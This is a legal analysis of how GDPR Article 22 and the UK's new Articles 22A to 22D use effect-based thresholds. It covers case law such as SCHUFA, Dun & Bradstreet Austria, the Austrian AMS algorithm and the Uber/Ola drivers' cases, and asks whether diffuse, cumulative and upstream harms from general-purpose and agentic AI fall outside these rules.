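# Effect-based risk thresholds and the harms of general-purpose and agentic AI

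## How effect-based thresholds work and what they might miss

An effect-based threshold is a legal condition under which a rule applies only if the use of a system has, or risks, an effect of a stated kind or size. Much of the law on automated decisions depends on such thresholds. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives that person rights against the bank, including the right to have a human look at the case and to contest the result. If a chatbot gives a million people slightly misleading answers about the tax on pension withdrawals, the same rules will probably give them no such rights, even though the mistakes may together cost far more than the loan was worth.

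The law treats the two cases differently because it assesses one decision about one person at a time. The bank's software refused a particular applicant after analysing their data, and the refusal may keep them from buying a car or a home. The chatbot makes no decisions about its readers. Each reader gets a paragraph of text, acts on it or ignores it, and loses a little or nothing.

Legislators had reason to reserve expensive safeguards for decisions whose effects matter to someone. Software makes an enormous number of trivial choices about people every day, such as which film to put first on a menu, and a right to human review of every one would cost a great deal and help hardly anybody. But a threshold might miss harms made up of many effects that each fall below it. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, can produce small effects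 on a great many people at once. An AI agent, which plans and takes actions with tools over several steps, can split one large effect into a string of small ones.

### The conditions of Article 22

The best-known threshold of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) gives data subjects, the people the data is about, a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This expressly includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal traits or behaviour. The right applies only if the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". A 1995 EU directive already contained a similar right.

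Above the threshold, a controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) may fully automate a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Below the threshold, Article 22 gives no rights, but the rest of the GDPR, including its duties of fairness and accuracy, still applies, as do consumer and discrimination law.

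A harm can fall outside Article 22 for reasons unrelated to its size. The most basic is that no one processed personal data, since the GDPR covers only information about an identified or identifiable person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing that definition in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, so that information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the same dataset could then be personal data for one firm in a processing chain and not for the next. The member states' negotiating position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission's change would have made Article 22 cover fewer cases while leaving its effect threshold the same.

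There must also be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. The EU's Court of Justice read it broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, holding that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Even on a broad reading, the chatbot's pension answer is a doubtful case. The software has not assessed anyone if every user who asks the same question gets much the same text. If it tailors the answer to a user's age and savings, it arguably has, and the next question is the answer's effect on the user.

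The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Regulators do not count a person who merely clicks "approve" as meaningful human involvement. The person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has to use them. The condition still takes a lot of software out of scope, because a firm can describe almost any tool as advice to its staff. The law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy reports that when the UK regulator talked to more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools, many called the tools decision support, but the evidence often showed no meaningful human involvement. Agents make human involvement harder to judge, because a person may approve a goal and never see the steps. Spain's data protection authority has addressed this problem in guidance.

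### How large an effect has to be

A legal effect is a change in someone's legal status, rights or entitlements, such as losing a housing benefit or being refused entry to a country. These effects are fairly easy to recognise. It is much harder to tell what "similarly significantly affects" someone. The standard reading comes from guidelines known as WP251. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, adopted them in 2017 and revised them in February 2018.

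Under WP251 a decision reaches the threshold if it has the potential to do any of the following:

- significantly affect the circumstances, behaviour or choices of the individuals concerned;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- at its most extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

The three tests are joined by "or", so a short-lived effect can qualify if it is strong enough. The effect need only be potential, so the threshold can be met before any harm occurs. But the first test is partly circular, because it defines a significant effect as one that significantly affects someone. The authorities relied mainly on examples to show what qualifies: credit, health services, jobs and university places.

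The authorities' discussion of advertising comes closest to the harms at issue here. They wrote that most targeted advertising will not have a similarly significant effect, but that it may, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects, how the firm delivers the advertisement, and whether it exploits a known vulnerability. One of their examples is a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, signs up, and falls further into debt. No single advertisement causes that harm, so the authorities were willing, at least in this example, to consider repeated exposure. But every part of the test concerns the effect on an individual, so a negligible effect on each of a million people would not meet it.

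### The United Kingdom's version

The UK kept the GDPR in its domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect, and treats a decision as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rest on special category data, such as data about health or religion. It also bars controllers from relying on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes approved in advance by law, to make them. Article 22C requires controllers to give the person information, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the decision. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which decisions do or do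 not count as having a similarly significant effect, so a government can move the threshold without a new Act.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, describes the reform as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. The effect that triggers the rules has hardly changed, but outside the restricted cases, a firm no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate a significant decision.

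On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the text was still marked as a draft on the ICO's website in June, so its examples show how the regulator was thinking but do not bind a court. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) describes a similarly significant effect as one with an "equivalent impact" on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. The impact must be equivalent to that of a legal effect, which sets the bar fairly high. The examples are more helpful than the definition, and they show that whether an effect counts as similarly significant often depends on something other than its size.

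| Example in the ICO's draft | Do the rules apply? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A business's system rejects a type of payment card | No | No separate decision: a human set the rule beforehand |
| A manager warns an employee whom the clocking-in system flagged as late | No | Not solely automated: the manager reviews the data and decides |
| A video service recommends films from viewing history | Usually not | Effect too slight |
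| A generative AI application summarises a meeting | In most cases not | Effect too slight |
| A system freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud | They can | Effect on the person's finances, with possible knock-on effects |
| A system sets a factory worker's pay for each shift | Yes | No human review, and the effects on the worker can be significant |
| An online game profiles children to keep them playing | Probably | Manipulation of behaviour and choices |

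The frozen account shows why the ICO calls context "key". Someone with savings at three banks may hardly notice a two-day freeze, but someone whose wages arrive in the frozen account the day before the rent is due may lose their home over it. The ICO accepts that when a firm takes similar decisions at scale, some people will feel a significant impact and others will not. It advises firms to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart. This is generous to the people affected, but it treats scale only as a reason to think that at least one person is seriously affected, so it does nothing for customers if the effect on every one of them is slight.

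The threshold is similarly lower for children. A decision that matters little to adults may have a significant effect on a child, and the ICO's example is behavioural advertising. Its list of things to consider covers credit, jobs, health care, housing, reputation, behaviour and choices, and includes a recommender that nudges teenagers towards unhealthy eating. A complaint about a feed or a chatbot would have to rely on the entries for behaviour and choices. The video example suggests that such a complaint will usually fail unless it involves a vulnerable group or deliberate manipulation.

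The meeting summary is the only example in the table that involves generative AI, and it comes from the draft's introductory page, ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026). The regulator excludes it because a summary is unlikely, in most cases, to lead to a legal or similarly significant effect. But if a summary of a disciplinary hearing wrongly recorded the employee as admitting the offence, the employee could be dismissed. Yet a manager would presumably read the summary and make the decision, so the dismissal would not count as a solely automated decision, even though it resulted from a software error.

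On the same page, the ICO warns that errors in automated processes "can scale quickly, affecting large numbers of people", and lists this among the risks that firms should weigh when they use automated decision-making. But it does not treat the number of people affected as a trigger for the rules, and it reminds firms that the provisions concern decisions about individuals.

In the factory worker's case, by contrast, the ICO treats the pay arrangement as a whole and considers its effect significant. A strict reading would treat each shift's rate as a separate decision and find each insignificant, because one shift at a slightly lower rate is a small loss. The ICO does not say how many such shifts add up to a significant effect.

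### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The EU may loosen its own version as well. Besides changing the definition of personal data, the Commission's Digital Omnibus would rewrite Article 22 as a permission, allowing significant decisions to be fully automated, but only under one of the three existing exceptions. The more practical change was to the exception for contracts. A firm that relies on it must currently show that automation is necessary, and a bank whose loan officers could make the decision may find that difficult. The Commission wanted the exception to apply whether or not a human could have made the decision. The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the first draft from the member states' negotiations, dated 20 February.

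That draft removed the amendment, and EDRi welcomed the deletion in March, warning that the amendment could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts. But in an explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council of the EU described the amendment as "reinstated" in a softer form. The article would remain a right with limited exceptions. Recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law, would adopt the Commission's position that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could also make it. The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May again combined a right in the article with that recital. A recital carries less force than an article, but the softer form may have much the same effect for a bank defending its loan software.

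The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White notes that talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the Commission and the other institutions were still working on the rulebook a month later. Until they adopt a common text, Article 22 continues to apply as it has since 2018.

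The Commission's proposal and the spring drafts all keep the phrase about legal and similarly significant effects. The dispute is about what a controller may do once a decision meets that threshold, so neither outcome would help people whose complaints concern effects below it.

### Diffuse, cumulative and upstream harm

Three kinds of harm are likely to slip under, or around, a threshold built like this.

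A **diffuse harm** is small for each person but large across a population. The chatbot's misleading pension answers, for example, cost a million readers a few pounds each.

A **cumulative harm** builds up for one person or group from many decisions or exposures that are each minor or isolated. For example, an online shop's software might charge the same customer two per cent extra on every order for ten years.

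An **upstream harm** starts with a supplier that makes no decision about the person harmed. Suppose a developer sells a model that underrates rental applicants with gaps in their work history, and a landlord uses it to reject them. The landlord makes the decision as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, but the flaw came from the developer, which is the provider, the firm that supplied the system.

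A little notation makes the differences clearer. Let *T* be the smallest effect that counts as significant for one person, and let *e* be the effect of one decision or output on one person. The effect condition is met only if *e* ≥ *T*. Now let a system have the same small effect *e*, below *T*, on each of *n* people. The total is

*n* × *e*,

which exceeds *T* as soon as *n* is greater than *T* / *e*, although nobody has crossed the threshold. With invented figures, if *T* is a loss of £1,000 and each misleading answer costs its reader £2, then 501 readers are enough. A million readers lose £2 million between them, two thousand times the threshold, and the rule still does not apply to any of them.

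For cumulative harm the sum runs over decisions about the same person. If *k* decisions have effects *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₖ, it is quite possible that

every *e*ⱼ < *T*, while *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ ≥ *T*.

Sixty shifts, each underpaid by £20, come to £1,200.

The two sums are not equally strong evidence, even though they look alike. In the cumulative case, the comparison with *T* is fair because one person has lost £1,200, which would have been legally significant as a single loss. The loss is missed only because each decision is assessed separately. A regulator could address this by assessing the whole series, as WP251 does with the loan advertisements and the ICO seems to do with shift pay.

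*T* is the wrong threshold for diffuse harm because it is based on how much one person should have to bear without special protection. Added up over a million people, even the small harm from a badly designed web form will almost always exceed it, so a rule that applied whenever *n* × *e* exceeded *T* would cover nearly every popular product. Legislators who want to address diffuse harm need a separate and much higher threshold for populations. They also have to decide whether to offset losses with benefits, since a chatbot that slightly misleads people about pensions may also have told many of them about a tax relief they had missed.

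Lowering *T* would not do much for diffuse harm either, because Article 22's remedies, human review and a chance to contest the outcome, are poorly suited to it. Hardly anyone will contest a £2 loss, and most of the million people affected will never learn that they had one.

Adding up individual harms can also understate the total. A refusal from one bank is a nuisance if the next bank will lend. But if every bank in the country uses the same score, the last refusal does far more damage than the first, and someone who assesses each refusal separately will miss that.

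In cases of upstream harm, changing *T* would not make the law cover the provider. The tenant whom the landlord turned away has already suffered an effect well above *T*, but the provider is not covered because it did not take a decision about that tenant. The law may still apply to the landlord, who perhaps cannot see why the model ranks people as it does and certainly cannot retrain it.

### Other triggers

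Lawmakers can also attach duties to something other than an effect on a person. Such duties can apply before anyone has been hurt, but they sometimes cover harmless systems.

A listed-use rule applies when someone uses a system for a purpose named in the law, such as ranking job applicants. The EU AI Act identifies most of its high-risk systems this way. A compute threshold applies when training a model takes more than a set number of operations, however the model is later used. A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as breaking into a computer network unaided. A user threshold applies once a service reaches a certain number of people. The EU's Digital Services Act sets this number at 45 million monthly users in the EU for online platforms and search engines.

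## Credit scores and the firms that supply them

Credit scoring is a good test of how far up a supply chain an effect-based threshold can apply, because a credit agency may never deal with the people it scores. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks and other firms information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to do a particular thing, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates them by assigning each person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as that group did.

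### The refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score, which was 85.96 per cent according to Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and described its methods in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

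OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges suspected that the score was already a decision under Article 22 and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had never interpreted that article.

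In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held on 7 December 2023 that an agency that automatically calculates a person's ability to pay makes an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with that person. The court therefore rejected SCHUFA's defence that the bank makes the decision, at least where the bank nearly always follows the score.

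### How the score met each condition

The CJEU went through the three conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR in order. On whether there was a decision, it noted that recital 71 allows a decision to include a "measure". It concluded that the term "decision" was broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will meet their payments.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The judges readily found this condition met, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. They applied the condition to the score, not to the loan refusal, so the score does not fall outside Article 22 just because a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

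The effect was harder to establish, because a credit score affects no one until someone acts on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's loan application if the score is too low, and concluded that the score itself affected the applicant at least significantly. Genicot finds it curious that the Court discussed the score's influence on the bank under "effect", when one might have expected it under "decision".

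The consequence is that a supplier can meet the effect condition only if its customer follows the score closely. That leaves out a kind of diffuse harm. Suppose a bad score raises an applicant's chance of refusal from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Among *n* applicants with bad scores, it causes about

*n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

extra refusals. In OQ's case *p*₁ was close to 1. But if lenders treat a score as one factor among many, it might raise the chance of refusal by only three percentage points. With a million applicants, that is still 30,000 refusals, each of them a significant effect on someone. No lender has drawn strongly on the score, so under the Court's test the agency has probably taken no decision about any of the 30,000.

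### The gap between agency and bank

The CJEU also had a practical reason for its broad reading. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have made an automated decision and so would not owe the applicant an explanation of the score. The bank might owe one, but generally could not give it because it does not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that firms would get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

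The Court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anybody invokes it, so SCHUFA's scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the article's three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden judges saw only one possible legal authorisation, in Germany's federal data protection act, and doubted that it was good enough because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to them.

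The test is hard to apply in advance. Genicot points out that the same score can be a decision if one bank treats it as conclusive, but not if another weighs it against other evidence. Yet the GDPR requires the agency to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how the banks, employers and insurers that buy the score will use it. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. That law requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, regardless of how the score is later used.

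### What explanation the agency owes

OQ had wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated her score. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses how much a scoring firm must tell someone in her position.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. In October 2019, an Austrian court held that the agency had not given her a proper explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided no new information.

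CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

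The CJEU instead held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision, which requires an explanation they can understand. The firm must provide one even if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. An agency might say, for instance, that the applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had sent to CK.

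This kind of explanation helps a person contest a mistake, but it is much less useful for finding a flaw that affects everybody a little. If an agency marks down a whole postcode by five points, each resident can learn whether five points would have changed their own result, but these individual answers don't show that the deduction is unjustified.

The Court ruled that a firm must give any information it considers a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This must be done case by case, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

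CK was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, which is much less serious than being refused a mortgage. The Court assumed that Article 22 applied, but no one had asked it whether the effect on CK was significant. The case is therefore weak evidence that the threshold for a significant effect is low.

### When the customer cannot point to a decision

Within two weeks of the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about what the ruling required of firms that score people. Later that year noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group in Vienna, published a redacted decision by the same authority. The authority prohibited the use of a complainant's credit scores for Article 22 decisions without his consent, and gave the scoring firm four weeks to explain the logic of its scoring to him in full. It rejected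 his request for a ban against a second company over automated decisions on an energy supply contract.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since made explanations harder to get. In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a customer's score in a credit agency's database. A lower court found that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, and thought this possibility was enough to oblige the agency to explain the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled that ruling on 11 June 2026. The lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about this customer, so it could not tell whether the score had decisively influenced one or what the effect had been. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already rejected, in December 2025, the view that a possible effect is enough.

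The ruling in the customer's favour did not stand because no decision had been established. Shoppers will often struggle to show one, since an online shop that distrusts a customer may leave "pay by invoice" off the checkout page, and the customer may assume that the shop does not offer it. Even a customer who can show that the shop withheld the option may face an argument about how much this affected them, because they could still have bought the goods by paying at once.

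A German regional court has made it easier to prove that a credit score influenced a decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), the court presumes that a company that pays for an agency's service is decisively influenced by the score, unless there is proof to the contrary. This is generous to claimants, because a company may pay for information that it treats as one factor among several. But the presumption concerns the score's influence on a decision, so it would not obviously help a shopper who cannot show that a decision was made.

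The CJEU may clarify some of this. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further request for a preliminary ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22.

### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

The *SCHUFA* reasoning soon spread beyond credit. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), had been developing a statistical model since 2016 to estimate the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a set number of days within a set period. The model used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case. The AMS then sorted job seekers into groups with high, medium or low chances.

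A person's group affected what help they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the middle group received intensive support. Those in the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training.

The AMS planned to make the tool compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited it, partly because it considered the scores automated decisions. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, reasoning that an adviser always made the final decision. The authority appealed.

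Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) set aside the lower court's ruling. It reasoned that the bank in *SCHUFA* had also made the final choice, yet the score still counted as a decision. A separation between the score and the final choice that might be only formal therefore could not settle the matter. The AMS had trained its advisers not to accept the result unquestioningly, but the judges held that a score could still be decisive for them. They sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on what other factors the advisers considered and how much weight these carried.

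The Verwaltungsgerichtshof went a little further than *SCHUFA*. In *SCHUFA*, a separate agency held the information needed to explain the score, and the bank that used the score lacked it. The AMS both produced and used its score, so it could have explained the score itself. The court nevertheless applied the test of decisive influence, which it read as covering cases where one organisation does both.

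The AMS won the second round of the case on 1 September 2025, when the Federal Administrative Court held that AMS advisers' involvement was substantive. PPC Land reports that the advisers had to interview each job seeker before assessing them, could correct the calculated value, and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from it when they disagreed. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and each office could monitor how often advisers made them. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but the court saw no sign that the advisers would do so despite the AMS's instructions and controls.

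Human involvement, rather than the size of the effect, therefore decided the case. The evidence for that involvement seems rather thin, though. The passages PPC Land quotes rely on training, instructions and monitoring, which show what the AMS wanted its advisers to do. A better measure would be how often advisers changed the score, and how often a change put someone in a different group. The compulsory version, which the authority had banned, never started, so nobody could have measured this for it.

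The Austrian Public Employment Service (AMS) had to delete everything connected with its algorithm project in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that the AMS would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as support for continued use of the tool.

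### When only some people get a human

The AMS advisers had to interview everyone, but many organisations use software to decide who reaches a human at all. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) uses simplified examples based on real systems to show how poorly Article 22 fits such processes.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. Software refuses the 200 with the lowest scores, and a loan officer carefully reads the other 800 files. Each of the 200 receives a solely automated refusal, so the software's screening affects them significantly. It has hardly any effect on the 800, because a person considers their applications afresh. An inspector who samples the process will find proper human review in four cases out of five and may well conclude that the bank does not automate its decisions. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether one assesses the bank's process in general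 or the decision about a particular applicant.

Binns and Veale identified four further complications:

- It may be unclear which step in a process is the decision.
- A step's significance could depend on the effects that it might have, or only on those that it did have.
- An early automated step can rule out an outcome before a human gets involved. If the software shows a landlord ten applicants out of sixty, the landlord chooses freely, but only among those ten.
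- Attention to the final step can distract from the importance of earlier ones.

*SCHUFA* partly resolves the first of these, because it allows an early step to count as a decision in its own right. The courts have not agreed on whether a potential effect is enough. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines accept a potential effect, while the Verwaltungsgerichtshof requires an actual one before a person can demand an explanation.

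This difference may not matter to the 200 refused applicants, since each can point to a refusal. It matters more to the bank, which has to tell applicants about automated decisions before it knows which group they will be in. The simplest solution, found in the ICO's draft guidance, is to give everyone the safeguards. This means offering human review to some people who have already had it. A bank may object to that, but the offer costs little if few of them accept.

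### Does the ruling reach model developers?

Suppose a lender uses a general-purpose AI model instead of a credit agency. It pastes an applicant's bank statements and employment history into the model, asks for a creditworthiness score out of 100, and refuses almost everyone who scores below 60. The developer may run the model on its own servers, or the lender may download it and run it in-house. The table compares the developer's position with SCHUFA's.

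| Link in the *SCHUFA* reasoning | Credit agency | Developer that hosts the model | Developer whose model the lender runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier processes the applicant's personal data | Yes, from its own files | Yes, usually on the lender's instructions | No |
| The output assesses one identified person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lender follows the output in almost all cases | Yes, as the Wiesbaden judges found | Yes, in this example | Yes, in this example |
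| The supplier is the controller for the assessment | Yes | Usually not | No |

The comparison with SCHUFA is weakest on controllership. The question the CJEU answered described one controller sending a score to another. SCHUFA decided to score people and chose the data and the method. In the example, the lender makes most of these choices. It decides to assess applicants, picks the documents and writes the prompt, while a developer that hosts the model typically processes the data on the lender's behalf, which makes it a processor under the GDPR. The duties to explain a decision and to provide human intervention belong to controllers. A developer that kept the bank statements to train its next model would be a controller for the training, but that would not make it the controller for the loan assessment.

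The lender in this example is more like the AMS than like OQ's bank. It produces the score with a tool and then acts on that score, so Article 22 already applies to the lender if no one properly reviews the result.

The best argument for extending *SCHUFA* to the developer is the one that persuaded the Court, that firms should not be able to divide up a decision until nobody can account for it. The lender must by law explain the score but cannot see why the model weighs a gap in employment so heavily. The developer can test and change the model. If the model is unfair to people with such gaps, every lender that uses it may repeat the mistake and blame the software. The lender could then change one applicant's result, but the developer would owe that applicant nothing under Article 22.

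The argument against seems stronger the more general-purpose the model is. A credit agency knows that its customers will use its scores to assess people, but the developer sells the same model to lenders, novelists and schoolchildren, so the difficulty that Genicot saw in predicting a score's use is far greater. Article 22 prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, so the developer would also need an exception for each applicant. It has no contract with the applicants, and where the lender runs the model itself, the developer does not know that they exist.

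The gap in protection is also narrower than it was for OQ. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, an explanation may consist of showing how different data would have changed the result. The lender can try to produce one by rerunning the model with a higher income or without the missed payment, which OQ's bank could not do because it had only received the score. The explanation may be unreliable, because a language model can give different scores for the same file, but the lender could run each version many times and compare the averages.

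Extending Article 22 of the GDPR to the model's developer would not necessarily get the model fixed. The developer would have to let applicants contest their assessments, but it could satisfy each applicant without changing the model. Duties to test and document the model, such as those in the EU AI Act, address the problem more directly.

The balance changes if a company between the developer and the lender builds a credit-scoring service on a general-purpose model, chooses the data and the criteria, and sells lenders a score for each named applicant. Even if it has never trained a model, that company does what SCHUFA did. If it also acts as a controller and lenders refuse almost everyone with a low score, the ruling should cover it. The same would apply to a developer that offered such a service itself. The US case *Mobley v. Workday* raises a related question under discrimination law about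 a supplier of hiring software.

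## Ride-hailing drivers, shadow bans and repeated small decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR refers to "a decision", but people who work or publish through a platform face thousands of decisions by the same firm. A ride-hailing app chooses a driver and a fare for every trip, and a social network ranks every post for every reader. Few of these choices matter much alone. Whether Article 22 helps therefore depends on whether a court treats the decision as the choice made for a single trip or post, or as the system or sanction behind them all.

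### The Uber and Ola drivers

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. In two, drivers asked how the firms' software managed their work, because they wanted to prove that the firms employed them. In the third, drivers contested Uber's decision to remove them from its app. The drivers relied on the right to an explanation in Article 15 of the GDPR. That right is tied to decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22, so the court had to classify the firms' systems. The table follows *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

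| Type of decision | Did Article 22 apply in 2021? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching drivers with passengers (Uber) | No | Effect: the drivers had not shown that it was significant |
| Assigning trips (Ola) | No | Effect, for the same reason |
| Building a driver's earnings profile (Ola) | No | Effect, for the same reason |
| Detecting irregularities (Ola) | No | Effect, for the same reason |
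| Deducting pay for rides judged invalid (Ola) | Yes | Effect: deductions touched the driver's rights under the contract |
| Deactivating a driver's account (Uber) | No | Human involvement: a team of staff made the decision |

The deduction qualified because it took away money that the contract had promised, which makes it resemble a legal effect more than a "similarly significant" one. The judges did not need to ask how many deductions a driver had suffered. The results seem reversed if compared by size, because a deduction for one invalid ride may cost a driver a few pounds, while the software that assigns trips influences the driver's whole income.

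The drivers' defeats are weak precedents because both depended on what the drivers had argued. The court thought they had not properly explained why the effect of matching was significant. The effect of deactivation was plainly serious, but Uber said its Operational Risk team made the decision after the software flagged possible fraud. The drivers did not dispute this, and Dutch civil courts treat an undisputed statement as proven.

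On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests but rejected one driver's. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the requests covered Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers, its "upfront pricing" of trips, and a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court confined the right to an explanation to Article 22 decisions, so it could grant these requests only if it accepted that the systems had a legal or similarly significant effect. On deactivation, the appeal judges examined Uber's risk team more closely and found that, for most of the drivers concerned, Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

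Both courts thus decided the deactivation cases on human involvement, with opposite results, and the rest on the effect on drivers. For repeated small decisions, the appeal court's reversal on matching matters most. Sending a driver to one passenger instead of another is trivial if it happens once. It is significant only in its cumulative effect on the driver's income over weeks or months, so the outcome makes most sense if the judges considered that longer period.

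The appeal court required the firms to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. It did not accept that trade secrets justified withholding everything. But Metikoš regrets that drivers get no explanation when a decision relies mainly on an algorithm but a person makes the final call. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

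### Scores that keep a running total

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reached a similar view of food-delivery work before the Dutch appeal. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million. Foodinho gave its riders an "excellence score" based on factors such as customer feedback and the number of deliveries, and riders with higher scores could book shifts before the others. The authority considered this an automated decision with a significant effect, because a low score could prevent a rider from getting work. Foodinho had given riders no proper way to reach a human or contest the result. In July 2021 the authority fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million over a comparable system, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho a further €5 million, partly because riders still had no adequate human review.

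One customer's poor rating would never meet the threshold in Article 22, but the score combined many such events, and the firm used it to allocate work. The Garante could assess the scoring system as a whole, so it did not have to add up the small events itself. It could also demand the firm's records, whereas the Dutch drivers had to rely on what a few workers managed to find out.

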